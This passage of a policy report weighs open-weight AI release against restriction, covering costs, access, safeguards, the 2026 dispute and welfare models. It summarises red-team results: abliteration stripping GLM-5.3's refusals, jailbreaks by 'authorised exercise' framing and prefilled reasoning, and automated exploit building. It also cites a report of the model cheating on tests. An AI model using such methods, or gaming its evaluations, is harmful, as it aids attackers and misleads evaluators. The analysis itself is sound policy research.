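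Suppose a health ministry rents two servers with eight chips each, at $4 per chip per hour. It would pay about $46,000 a month, not counting engineers' salaries. If each question costs 2.1 cents through Moonshot's service, as in the clinic example, the ministry would have to ask about 2.2 million questions a month before renting servers became cheaper. A clinic will never need that many, but a large country's health service might.

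Most clinics would therefore have to use K3 on someone else's computers, though they could choose among several hosts. A clinic that doesn't want to depend on a host can run a smaller model, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, on its own computers if that model is good enough for the task.

Tse and colleagues argue that high hardware costs also limit misuse, because only well-resourced groups can run and retrain the largest open models. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, which has an interest in this being true. But while a clinic needs a model all year, a criminal may need one for only a day, and renting the ministry's 16 chips for that long would cost about $1,500.

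A smaller model may also be enough for an attack. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known software flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser. The smaller model combined the flaws into a working attack. This took the model eight hours and the researcher 20 minutes, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A novice could have afforded this but might not have known what to ask for.

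### Whether safeguards survive release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 with a technique called abliteration, which weakens a model's tendency to refuse requests. Kumari reports that the refusal rate fell from over 90 per cent to about 3 per cent on one set of harmful requests and 2 per cent on another, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. Other developers published altered versions within days of the launch, so an attacker did not need to learn the technique.

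A more durable approach is to stop a model from learning dangerous things by removing texts about them from its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such filters. Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about biological weapons, and one filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards did, but they could still use dangerous information included in a request.

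Filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues note that a version OpenAI researchers tried on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, was ineffective. The evidence suggests that filters are better at removing a whole field of science than a narrow topic, and that they do little to make a model keep refusing harmful requests. The filter that used little compute also discarded many harmless documents. If these include ordinary texts on viruses, a clinic may end up with a model that has learned less about infections.

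Computer security is harder still, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether someone wants to exploit it or fix it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. A developer could make a model bad at both, but small organisations would then lose a tool they could use to defend themselves.

Other researchers try to make a model "unlearn" what it knows, or train it so that it is hard to change later. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any such safeguard, so these methods can only make removal expensive. If removing a safeguard took $100,000 worth of expertise and computing, most individuals could not afford it, but one group could pay once and share the altered model with everyone. Removal therefore has to cost more than the richest attacker who is willing to share can afford.

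Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set priorities for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, consider training-data filtering currently the hardest safeguard to remove from open weights. They also recommend preparing society for misuse, since nobody can rely on prevention once the weights are public. As of 2026, then, a developer has some chance of publishing a model that is useful for medicine but poor at making biological weapons, though it has no comparable way to publish one that programs well and cannot hack.

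### What a release adds to existing risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the danger of publishing a model's weights depends on its marginal risk, or what it adds to existing dangers. They suggest estimating this in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
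3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose criminals already hack 20 hospitals a year and would hack 30 with the help of a new open model. The marginal risk is the ten extra hacks a year. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in three months, the release adds only about two and a half hacks in total. The benefits shrink in the same way, because a clinic that could get an equally good model three months later gains only three months of better diagnoses.

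Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier research had skipped some of these steps, so it could not show how much risk open models added. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws low, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce and which victims could do little to prevent.

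Their method is still sound, but their conclusion about software flaws is out of date. No model available to them in 2024 could build a complete attack without human help, but GLM-5.3 can, so the fourth step of their method now leads to a different conclusion.

The answer also depends on what one compares a release with. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can do much more than one with the best open model of early 2026. GLM-5.3 may add little technical ability beyond that of the strongest closed models of the time, but it greatly expands access for people whom the providers of those models would have blocked. Z.ai could argue that someone else would soon have published a similar model. However, every developer can use this excuse, and the next one might not have released its model if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3.

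### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Restricting access to a closed model works only until people can get a substitute, so the value of a restriction depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Researchers measure this gap by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a gap of about four months. On the networks, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025, a gap of about seven months. AISI has less confidence in the network result because it used fewer networks than tasks.

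In September 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated how far GLM-5.3 lagged, according to Kumari. Barry made a separate estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Bengio and colleagues give a wider range because their estimate covers many abilities.

| Estimate | Open models compared | Ability | Lag (months) |
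|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Computer security | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Computer security | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6–7 |
| Bengio and colleagues | Various | Various | 3–12 |

The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, so it is unclear whether the lag has kept shrinking since the summer. A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If models' abilities double every eight months, an open model eight months behind is half as capable as the best closed one. If they start doubling every four months, an open model four months behind is also half as capable.

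Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. K3 never took full control, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In an attack on a small simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, partly on the basis of these results, that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

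But GLM-5.3, released the following month, did much better. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on Chrome flaws, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as too dangerous for general release, so an open model nearly matched it on this test about four months later. OpenAI's Astra models have since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network, and the lag will now depend on how soon an open model can do the same.

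Open models are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the same money, a small bank could test its defences about 45 times as often with DeepSeek, but a criminal could also try to break into about 45 times as many banks.

If open models are about five months behind, a company or country that restricts access to a dangerous ability keeps it from the public for about that long, unless developers elsewhere hold back too. The delay can still prevent a lot of harm if defenders use it well. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find a flaw in January, and the software company publishes a patch in February. A bank that installs the patch in March is protected against this flaw before attackers get a comparable open model in June. A hospital that updates its software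 only once a year might be exposed until the following February.

The short lag also limits how much restriction harms poor people. A clinic without access to the best closed model may be able to use something equally good within a year, and often sooner. Whether the months of protection outweigh the months of lost benefits depends on the ability being restricted and on what defenders do in the meantime.

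The lag is partly a result of policy. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, which takes far less computing power than starting from scratch. It is hard to distil a model that only a few approved organisations can query, so restricting access may delay substitutes as well as misuse. But Özcan and colleagues point out that developers have no common standard for deciding what is safe to publish, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

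### Who gets access to the strongest models

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

The partners Anthropic named at the launch were large American organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The list of launch partners does not show whether these other organisations, or any that joined later, included a government, bank or security team from a poor country.

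It makes sense to give the makers of widely used software access first. A clinic in Malawi that runs Windows and Chrome benefits when Microsoft and Google fix flaws, even if nobody in Malawi has access to the model, provided its computers are new enough to receive the updates. But finding flaws faster creates more work for the people who write patches. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

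A programme that admits only the biggest software companies would miss some of the software that poor countries depend on. For example, health ministries in dozens of poorer countries keep their statistics in DHIS2, free software coordinated by the University of Oslo. Letting its maintainers use the strongest models would help protect all those ministries without giving any of them the model. But a mobile money company or central bank that has written its own software would need access itself, or a trusted security firm to test its systems.

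Poor countries also have little say in who gets access. A company choosing which defenders can use its model will naturally start with customers and partners it already knows, and its government may object to some of the other candidates. A developer could set aside places for computer emergency teams in poor countries and pay for their use of the model. This would cost little compared with training the model, but the teams would also need enough staff to deal with what it found.

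### The dispute of 2026

Governments and companies began arguing over open weights much more publicly in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the US government's orders. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the order. Anyone who downloaded it had a model that the US government could not withdraw. Kimi K3 followed in July and came close to the best American models. PPC Land describes reports from around that time that parts of the Trump administration were considering restricting Chinese models.

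Twenty-five organisations published an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They argue that open weights let organisations choose a cheap model for simple jobs, keep control of their own data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, but think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, since a breach or hidden fault in one could affect everyone who uses it. Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

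Many of the signatories stand to profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, Dell sells the servers and Microsoft rents out computers. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish their own open models. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, which would otherwise have to buy from closed developers. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed later, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

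Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg 2026). The letter argues mainly by comparison with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet because developers everywhere could study and improve it. The comparison is good on cost and competition but weaker on safety. A programmer can find and correct a mistake by reading open-source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights this way. Outsiders can still find faults in an open model by testing it. However, Tse and colleagues note that an improved version helps only those who choose to install it, while the provider of a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once.

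The signatories base their case on American prosperity and do not discuss poor countries. Their arguments about price and control would apply at least as well to a hospital in Nairobi, though the hospital would have a harder time paying for the computers.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It also would not stop the Chinese government from building powerful models for its army and police, which he considers the greater danger.

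Amodei supports three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it.

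Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if its open competitors became weaker. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied that he was trying to protect his business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic also sells to the American government and defence sector, and argues that Amodei's concern about China is therefore about the wrong state having powerful AI. In the firm's view, that may be good American policy but is not an argument about safety. This criticism is fair to his position on chips but not to his proposal for testing, which would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

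Amodei's proposals could also affect people he does not discuss. The strongest open models come from China, and chip controls would delay them if they worked as he intends. A start-up in Lagos that builds on Qwen or DeepSeek would then have to wait longer for a better free model or pay for a closed one. It would lose little if Meta or another American company published an equally good model. Unlike Amodei, Nvidia has an interest in opposing the controls, because they stop it from selling its best chips in China.

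Amodei and the signatories disagree about whether defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model, but they have different dangers in mind. The signatories refer to computer security, where an open model can help a company find its own flaws. Amodei's example is biology, where he fears that attackers would be years ahead of any defence. Both could be right, in which case it would make sense to treat open models differently according to what they can do, instead of applying one rule to all of them.

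GLM-5.3 then made the argument about computer security more urgent. In a test by Fasano and colleagues, the model refused a plainly malicious request but helped 64 per cent of the time when they described the attack as an authorised security exercise. When they also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, it helped 92 per cent of the time, and a version of the model without refusals always helped. The same methods failed against Anthropic's own models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

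Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor. But its findings about GLM-5.3's abilities broadly match CAISI's, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular also saw the model succeed in multi-stage attacks. CAISI is part of the American government, which wants American companies to stay ahead. Independent tests from a country that sells neither chips nor models would be more convincing to governments in Africa or South Asia, which have to decide whether to use the model.

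If a US ban on Chinese models stopped American cloud companies from hosting them, a Kenyan company that rents those companies' computers would have to find another host. The ban would not remove any copies from computers in Kenya, or from criminals' computers anywhere.

China presents its open models partly as help for poorer countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with the Global South. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights let people in developing regions study and adapt the most advanced AI, for instance by training it in languages that large companies neglect. Open release also brings the Chinese state influence and brings Z.ai and Moonshot paying customers for their hosted models, but these motives do not make the models less useful to a clinic.

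Z.ai and Anthropic agree on more than their dispute suggests. In the framework that Z.ai helped write, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because they cannot monitor how open models are used after release. They also note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Until someone does, Z.ai and Anthropic can both support testing and still disagree about whether a model like GLM-5.3 should have passed.

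## Calculating when restriction does more good than harm

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. Commey builds a welfare model around this point that adds up each release policy's benefits and harms to society. The result depends on who finds a substitute, how quickly, and what they do with it.

### Whom a restriction delays

Commey divides the people who might use a powerful model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers, who become more numerous as public access gets easier, have few such options. Defenders are the many separate organisations and programmers who protect their own systems or maintain software that others use.

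The developer chooses among four policies: controlling access (by hosting the model or limiting it to approved users), giving defenders access first and then releasing the weights openly, releasing the weights openly at once with safeguards, and releasing them openly at once with minimal restrictions.

While access is controlled, members of each group find substitutes at a constant rate, λ. If λ is 0.70 a year, a defender without a substitute has about a 1.3 per cent chance of finding one in any given week, however long she has already looked. The average wait is 1/λ, or 1.43 years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights makes a difference at time t only to people who would otherwise still have nothing. If the model adds an amount q to what its user can do, release therefore adds

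q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability at that time. The table uses Commey's main assumptions about the first two groups, assumes that opportunistic attackers never find a substitute, and sets q to 1 for everyone.

| Group | λ (per year) | Average wait for a substitute | Capability that release adds after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.06 |
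| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | Never find one | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, because defenders are slower to find substitutes. If a capability did as much good in defenders' hands as harm in those adversaries' hands, and only these two groups mattered, the good from release would exceed the harm by 0.11 after one year. But opportunistic attackers gain the full 1.00 from release. If they did even 11 per cent as much damage as sophisticated adversaries with the same capability, release would do more harm than good. After three years, 6 per cent would be enough.

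The first two groups can also change places if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Release then adds 0.68 to the adversaries' capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders'.

### The threshold between control and release

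Control achieves less the faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey proves that the better policy switches from control to release at no more than one rate of substitution.

Suppose that giving sophisticated adversaries the model today would cause 100 units of harm over time. Release also has other effects, mainly better defence and wider benefits minus opportunistic misuse, and these are worth 40 units. If the adversaries could never find a substitute, release would leave society 60 units worse off. Call this loss, as a share of the 100 units of harm, θ. It is 0.6 here, and the threshold is

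λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

The discount rate, ρ, sets how much less later harm counts than harm today. Commey uses 0.35, so harm a year from now counts about 30 per cent less. The threshold is then 0.525 a year, or an average wait of 1.9 years for adversaries to find a substitute. Release is better if they would find one faster than that. At the threshold, they would still do 60 units of harm under control, so control prevents 40 units, equal to the value of release's other effects.

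Sometimes there is no threshold. If opportunistic misuse brings the value of release's other effects down to −10, control is better even when sophisticated adversaries already have a substitute, because it still keeps the model from everyone else. Proof that a hostile state already has a comparable model is therefore not enough to justify publishing the weights. If the other effects are worth more than 100, release is better even when sophisticated adversaries would never find a substitute.

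The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. If ρ were 0.05 and θ stayed at 0.6, release would be better unless adversaries needed more than 13 years on average to find a substitute. A planner who cares more about the distant future gives more weight to the years when adversaries would have a substitute anyway. In practice θ would probably change as well, since most defenders would also have a substitute by then. Commey does not vary the discount rate, so the results do not show how much depends on it.

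### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public gets the weights. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed, and the second adjusts for the fact that it does close. In Commey's slow case, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months and the window lasts one year, so the chance of success is about 11 per cent. Extending the window would hardly help, because the chance would be only one in nine even if the window never closed.

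Under Commey's main assumptions, defenders need about five months and adversaries a little over a year. A window of 1.72 years would then work 72 per cent of the time, and a two-week window, about as long as Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, would work 9 per cent.

A rival model is more favourable to giving defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a developer decides when an attacker gets an AI model that a defender already has. Each week, both sides try to complete the next step in a race over software flaws. The defender has more steps, and then has to wait nine weeks for customers to install the patch. The attacker can also build an attack by working backwards from the patch.

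In this game, giving both sides better models barely helps the defender. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's total losses barely changed. This counts against Zuckerberg's claim that equal access would make every system safer, at least while patches take weeks to reach customers. The best policy for releasing Mythos Preview was to give the defender a head start of about 168 days, which brought the frequency back to 0.27.

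Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of ability from a panel of five simulated security experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not from measurements. When they varied the estimates by about as much as the panel disagreed, a head start was still the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of the trials, depending on the models compared. But every trial assumed that the attacker could not get a comparable model elsewhere during the window.

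Under Commey's formula, if defenders need five months on average, a 168-day window works 68 per cent of the time when adversaries have no substitutes. The figure falls to 49 per cent if adversaries find a substitute in six months on average. The game also has only one attacker, so it leaves out the opportunists whom publication would enable.

### What 2,048 combinations of assumptions show

Commey then compares all four policies in a fuller model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more damage than a small one. Under the main assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years narrowly beats publishing with safeguards, followed by control and then minimally restricted weights. The 1.72 years is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it is not a recommendation. It is also almost four times as long as the best window in Landolt and colleagues'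 game.

The main assumptions are illustrative, so Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including the amount of opportunistic misuse and how quickly defenders install protection. A second test used wider ranges for the same inputs.

| Policy | Best in main scan (%) | Best in wider scan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| Defender-first window | 31.3 | 23.7 |
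| Controlled access | 18.3 | 32.3 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8 | 10.6 |

These shares depend on the range of assumptions scanned, so they are not probabilities. For example, someone who wears a coat below 10 degrees will wear one at half of the temperatures between 0 and 20, but at only a quarter of those between 0 and 40, and neither figure measures how often the weather is cold. Control's share rises from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent only because the wider scan includes more extreme assumptions. In a third scan, with narrower ranges, it was 7.7 per cent.

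The scan is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Control was best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. That share fell from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent between the lowest and highest quarters for the benefits of wider access. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes made less difference, with control's share falling only from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent as they got faster. The number of new attackers a release creates and the good it does for everyone else may therefore matter more than how long a restriction delays sophisticated adversaries.

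Two of Commey's assumptions look too favourable to the policies they describe. The first is that safeguards on open weights deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse; the lowest figure in the main scan is 30 per cent. But an opportunist can download one of the altered versions of GLM-5.3 that no longer refuse. Publishing with safeguards would then be much more like publishing without them, the policy that did worst in the main scan.

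The other assumption is that control cuts opportunistic misuse to 4 per cent of what it would be under minimally restricted release. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards providers and tools that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden public AI tools. This shows that people get around bans, but it is weak evidence about misuse, because office workers who want a quick summary are not attackers.

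Better evidence would narrow the ranges. Commey lists six things that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How much time and money different defenders need to get one that they can legally use.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into tested, installed protection.
4. How many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
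5. How much extra protection comes from letting many more defenders take part, and how the cost of protection compares with the cost of attack.
6. How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own computers.

The lag between open and closed models is not an answer to the first question, because an adversary might steal a closed model before an open one catches up, or might need months to put an open one to use.

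### Where substitutes come from

The formula treats each person's search for a substitute as separate, but a single release can give everyone a substitute at once. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, adversaries, opportunists and defenders all got it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the formula excludes such shared events. If a rival would have published an equally good model six months later, then after a year the first release has added nothing to what any group can do. The formula still assigns opportunists the full 1.00, which is correct only if every other developer also withholds equally good models.

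*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) uses a game to help explain why some developers keep their models closed. Each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best competitor as possible, or as little behind. A developer that publishes its model gets improvements from outside programmers and a better reputation, but its competitors also learn from the model. Suppose publishing would move a trailing developer forward by three units and the leader by one. The trailing developer would close the gap by two, so it publishes. If publishing would move the leader forward by three but its closest rival by four, the leader's lead would shrink, so it keeps its model closed.

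This fits Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish models while trailing the best American ones. But Mladenovic and colleagues count only scientific progress, so their game cannot show whether publication does more good than harm. It also leaves out commercial motives, such as winning customers for a hosted service.

Substitutes also become easier to make. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that at first only a few large investors can train a model with a new dangerous ability, but more people can recreate it as training gets more efficient. The rates in Commey's model would then rise over time, and even opportunists would eventually find substitutes, so restriction would delay them but not stop them permanently. If their rate averaged 0.3 over three years, release would add 0.41 to their capability at the end instead of 1.00.

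### The value of waiting to learn

Delaying publication is more valuable if people use the time to find out how dangerous a model is. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that publishing it is worth 100 if it is safe and −80 if it is dangerous. Publishing today is worth 10 on average. If a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe but lose a tenth of the benefits, waiting is worth 45, because the developer publishes the safe model for 90 and withholds the dangerous one. Commey's framework leaves out this gain from learning. In it, the developer chooses a policy and its timing at the start, and the danger of being unable to recall the weights is a fixed penalty.

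Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse how a regulator should act when a company can't undo a release and may not care enough about the harm to others. In their model, people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. The regulator gets the best result it can guarantee, whatever the company privately knows, by limiting how fast the company can expand the technology and revising the limit as evidence arrives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that adoption should be gradual, and that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

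*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that faster adoption is generally better when people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, because the harms come to light sooner and people can react to them. The argument is stronger if adoption can be reversed, so it supports opening a hosted service to the public quickly more than publishing weights quickly, since published weights can't be recalled.

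### What the calculation implies for poor users

Under the formula, release adds more capability for people who are slow to find substitutes, as many poor users are. If a clinic finds substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years, release adds 0.82 to its expected capability after one year, compared with 0.50 for Commey's average defender.

Using one average for all defenders leaves out much of this gain. Suppose half of them find substitutes at a rate of 1.3 and half at 0.1, which keeps the average at 0.70. After three years, release adds 0.38 to the capability of the whole group instead of the 0.12 in the table, and almost all of the gain goes to the slow half. This is a good argument for the diffusion side, since a restriction that delays a bank by a few months may delay a poor clinic by many years.

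But the clinic also has to be able to use the model. If it lacks so many complements that q is only 0.2, release adds 0.16 to its capability, less than half of what a sophisticated adversary gains. Commey's main assumptions largely leave out this problem, because they treat everyone as able to use the weights on the day they appear. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that publishing a model does not ensure that people have the computers and technical skill to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $187,000 a month at $4 per chip per hour.

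Renting chips nearby is often impossible too. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. The United States and China had 49 regions with such centres, and all other countries together had 52. Smaller open models can run on ordinary servers, and Gomes regards them as one of the main ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. A small model may be enough to summarise patients' notes but not to find flaws in a hospital's software, so the same clinic's q can be high for one task and low for another.

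Commey tested what happens when people need time to put the weights to use. Immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders started using the weights before sophisticated adversaries did. A large software company might manage that, but a clinic without technical staff probably would not.

The four policies also leave out the option that would suit many poor users best, a cheap hosted service that anyone with a phone can use. Commey puts hosted services and access for approved users into one category, control, and assumes that it reaches only 18 per cent as much of the defensive effort as open weights do. That figure may be fair for a programme like Project Glasswing, but it is much too low for a service open to anyone. Such a service would also enable more misuse than access limited to approved users, though less than open weights if the provider's safeguards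 work. Adding it as a fifth policy might change the ranking.

Finally, the model adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. Suppose one policy brings $100 million in benefits to rich hospitals and nothing to poor clinics, while another brings $50 million to the hospitals and $40 million to the clinics. The first has the higher total. But if a dollar does ten times as much good for the clinics' patients as for the hospitals', the second policy is worth four and a half times as much as the first. The same weighting would not always favour release, because it would also make attacks on poor people count for more, and poor people often have the weakest defences.
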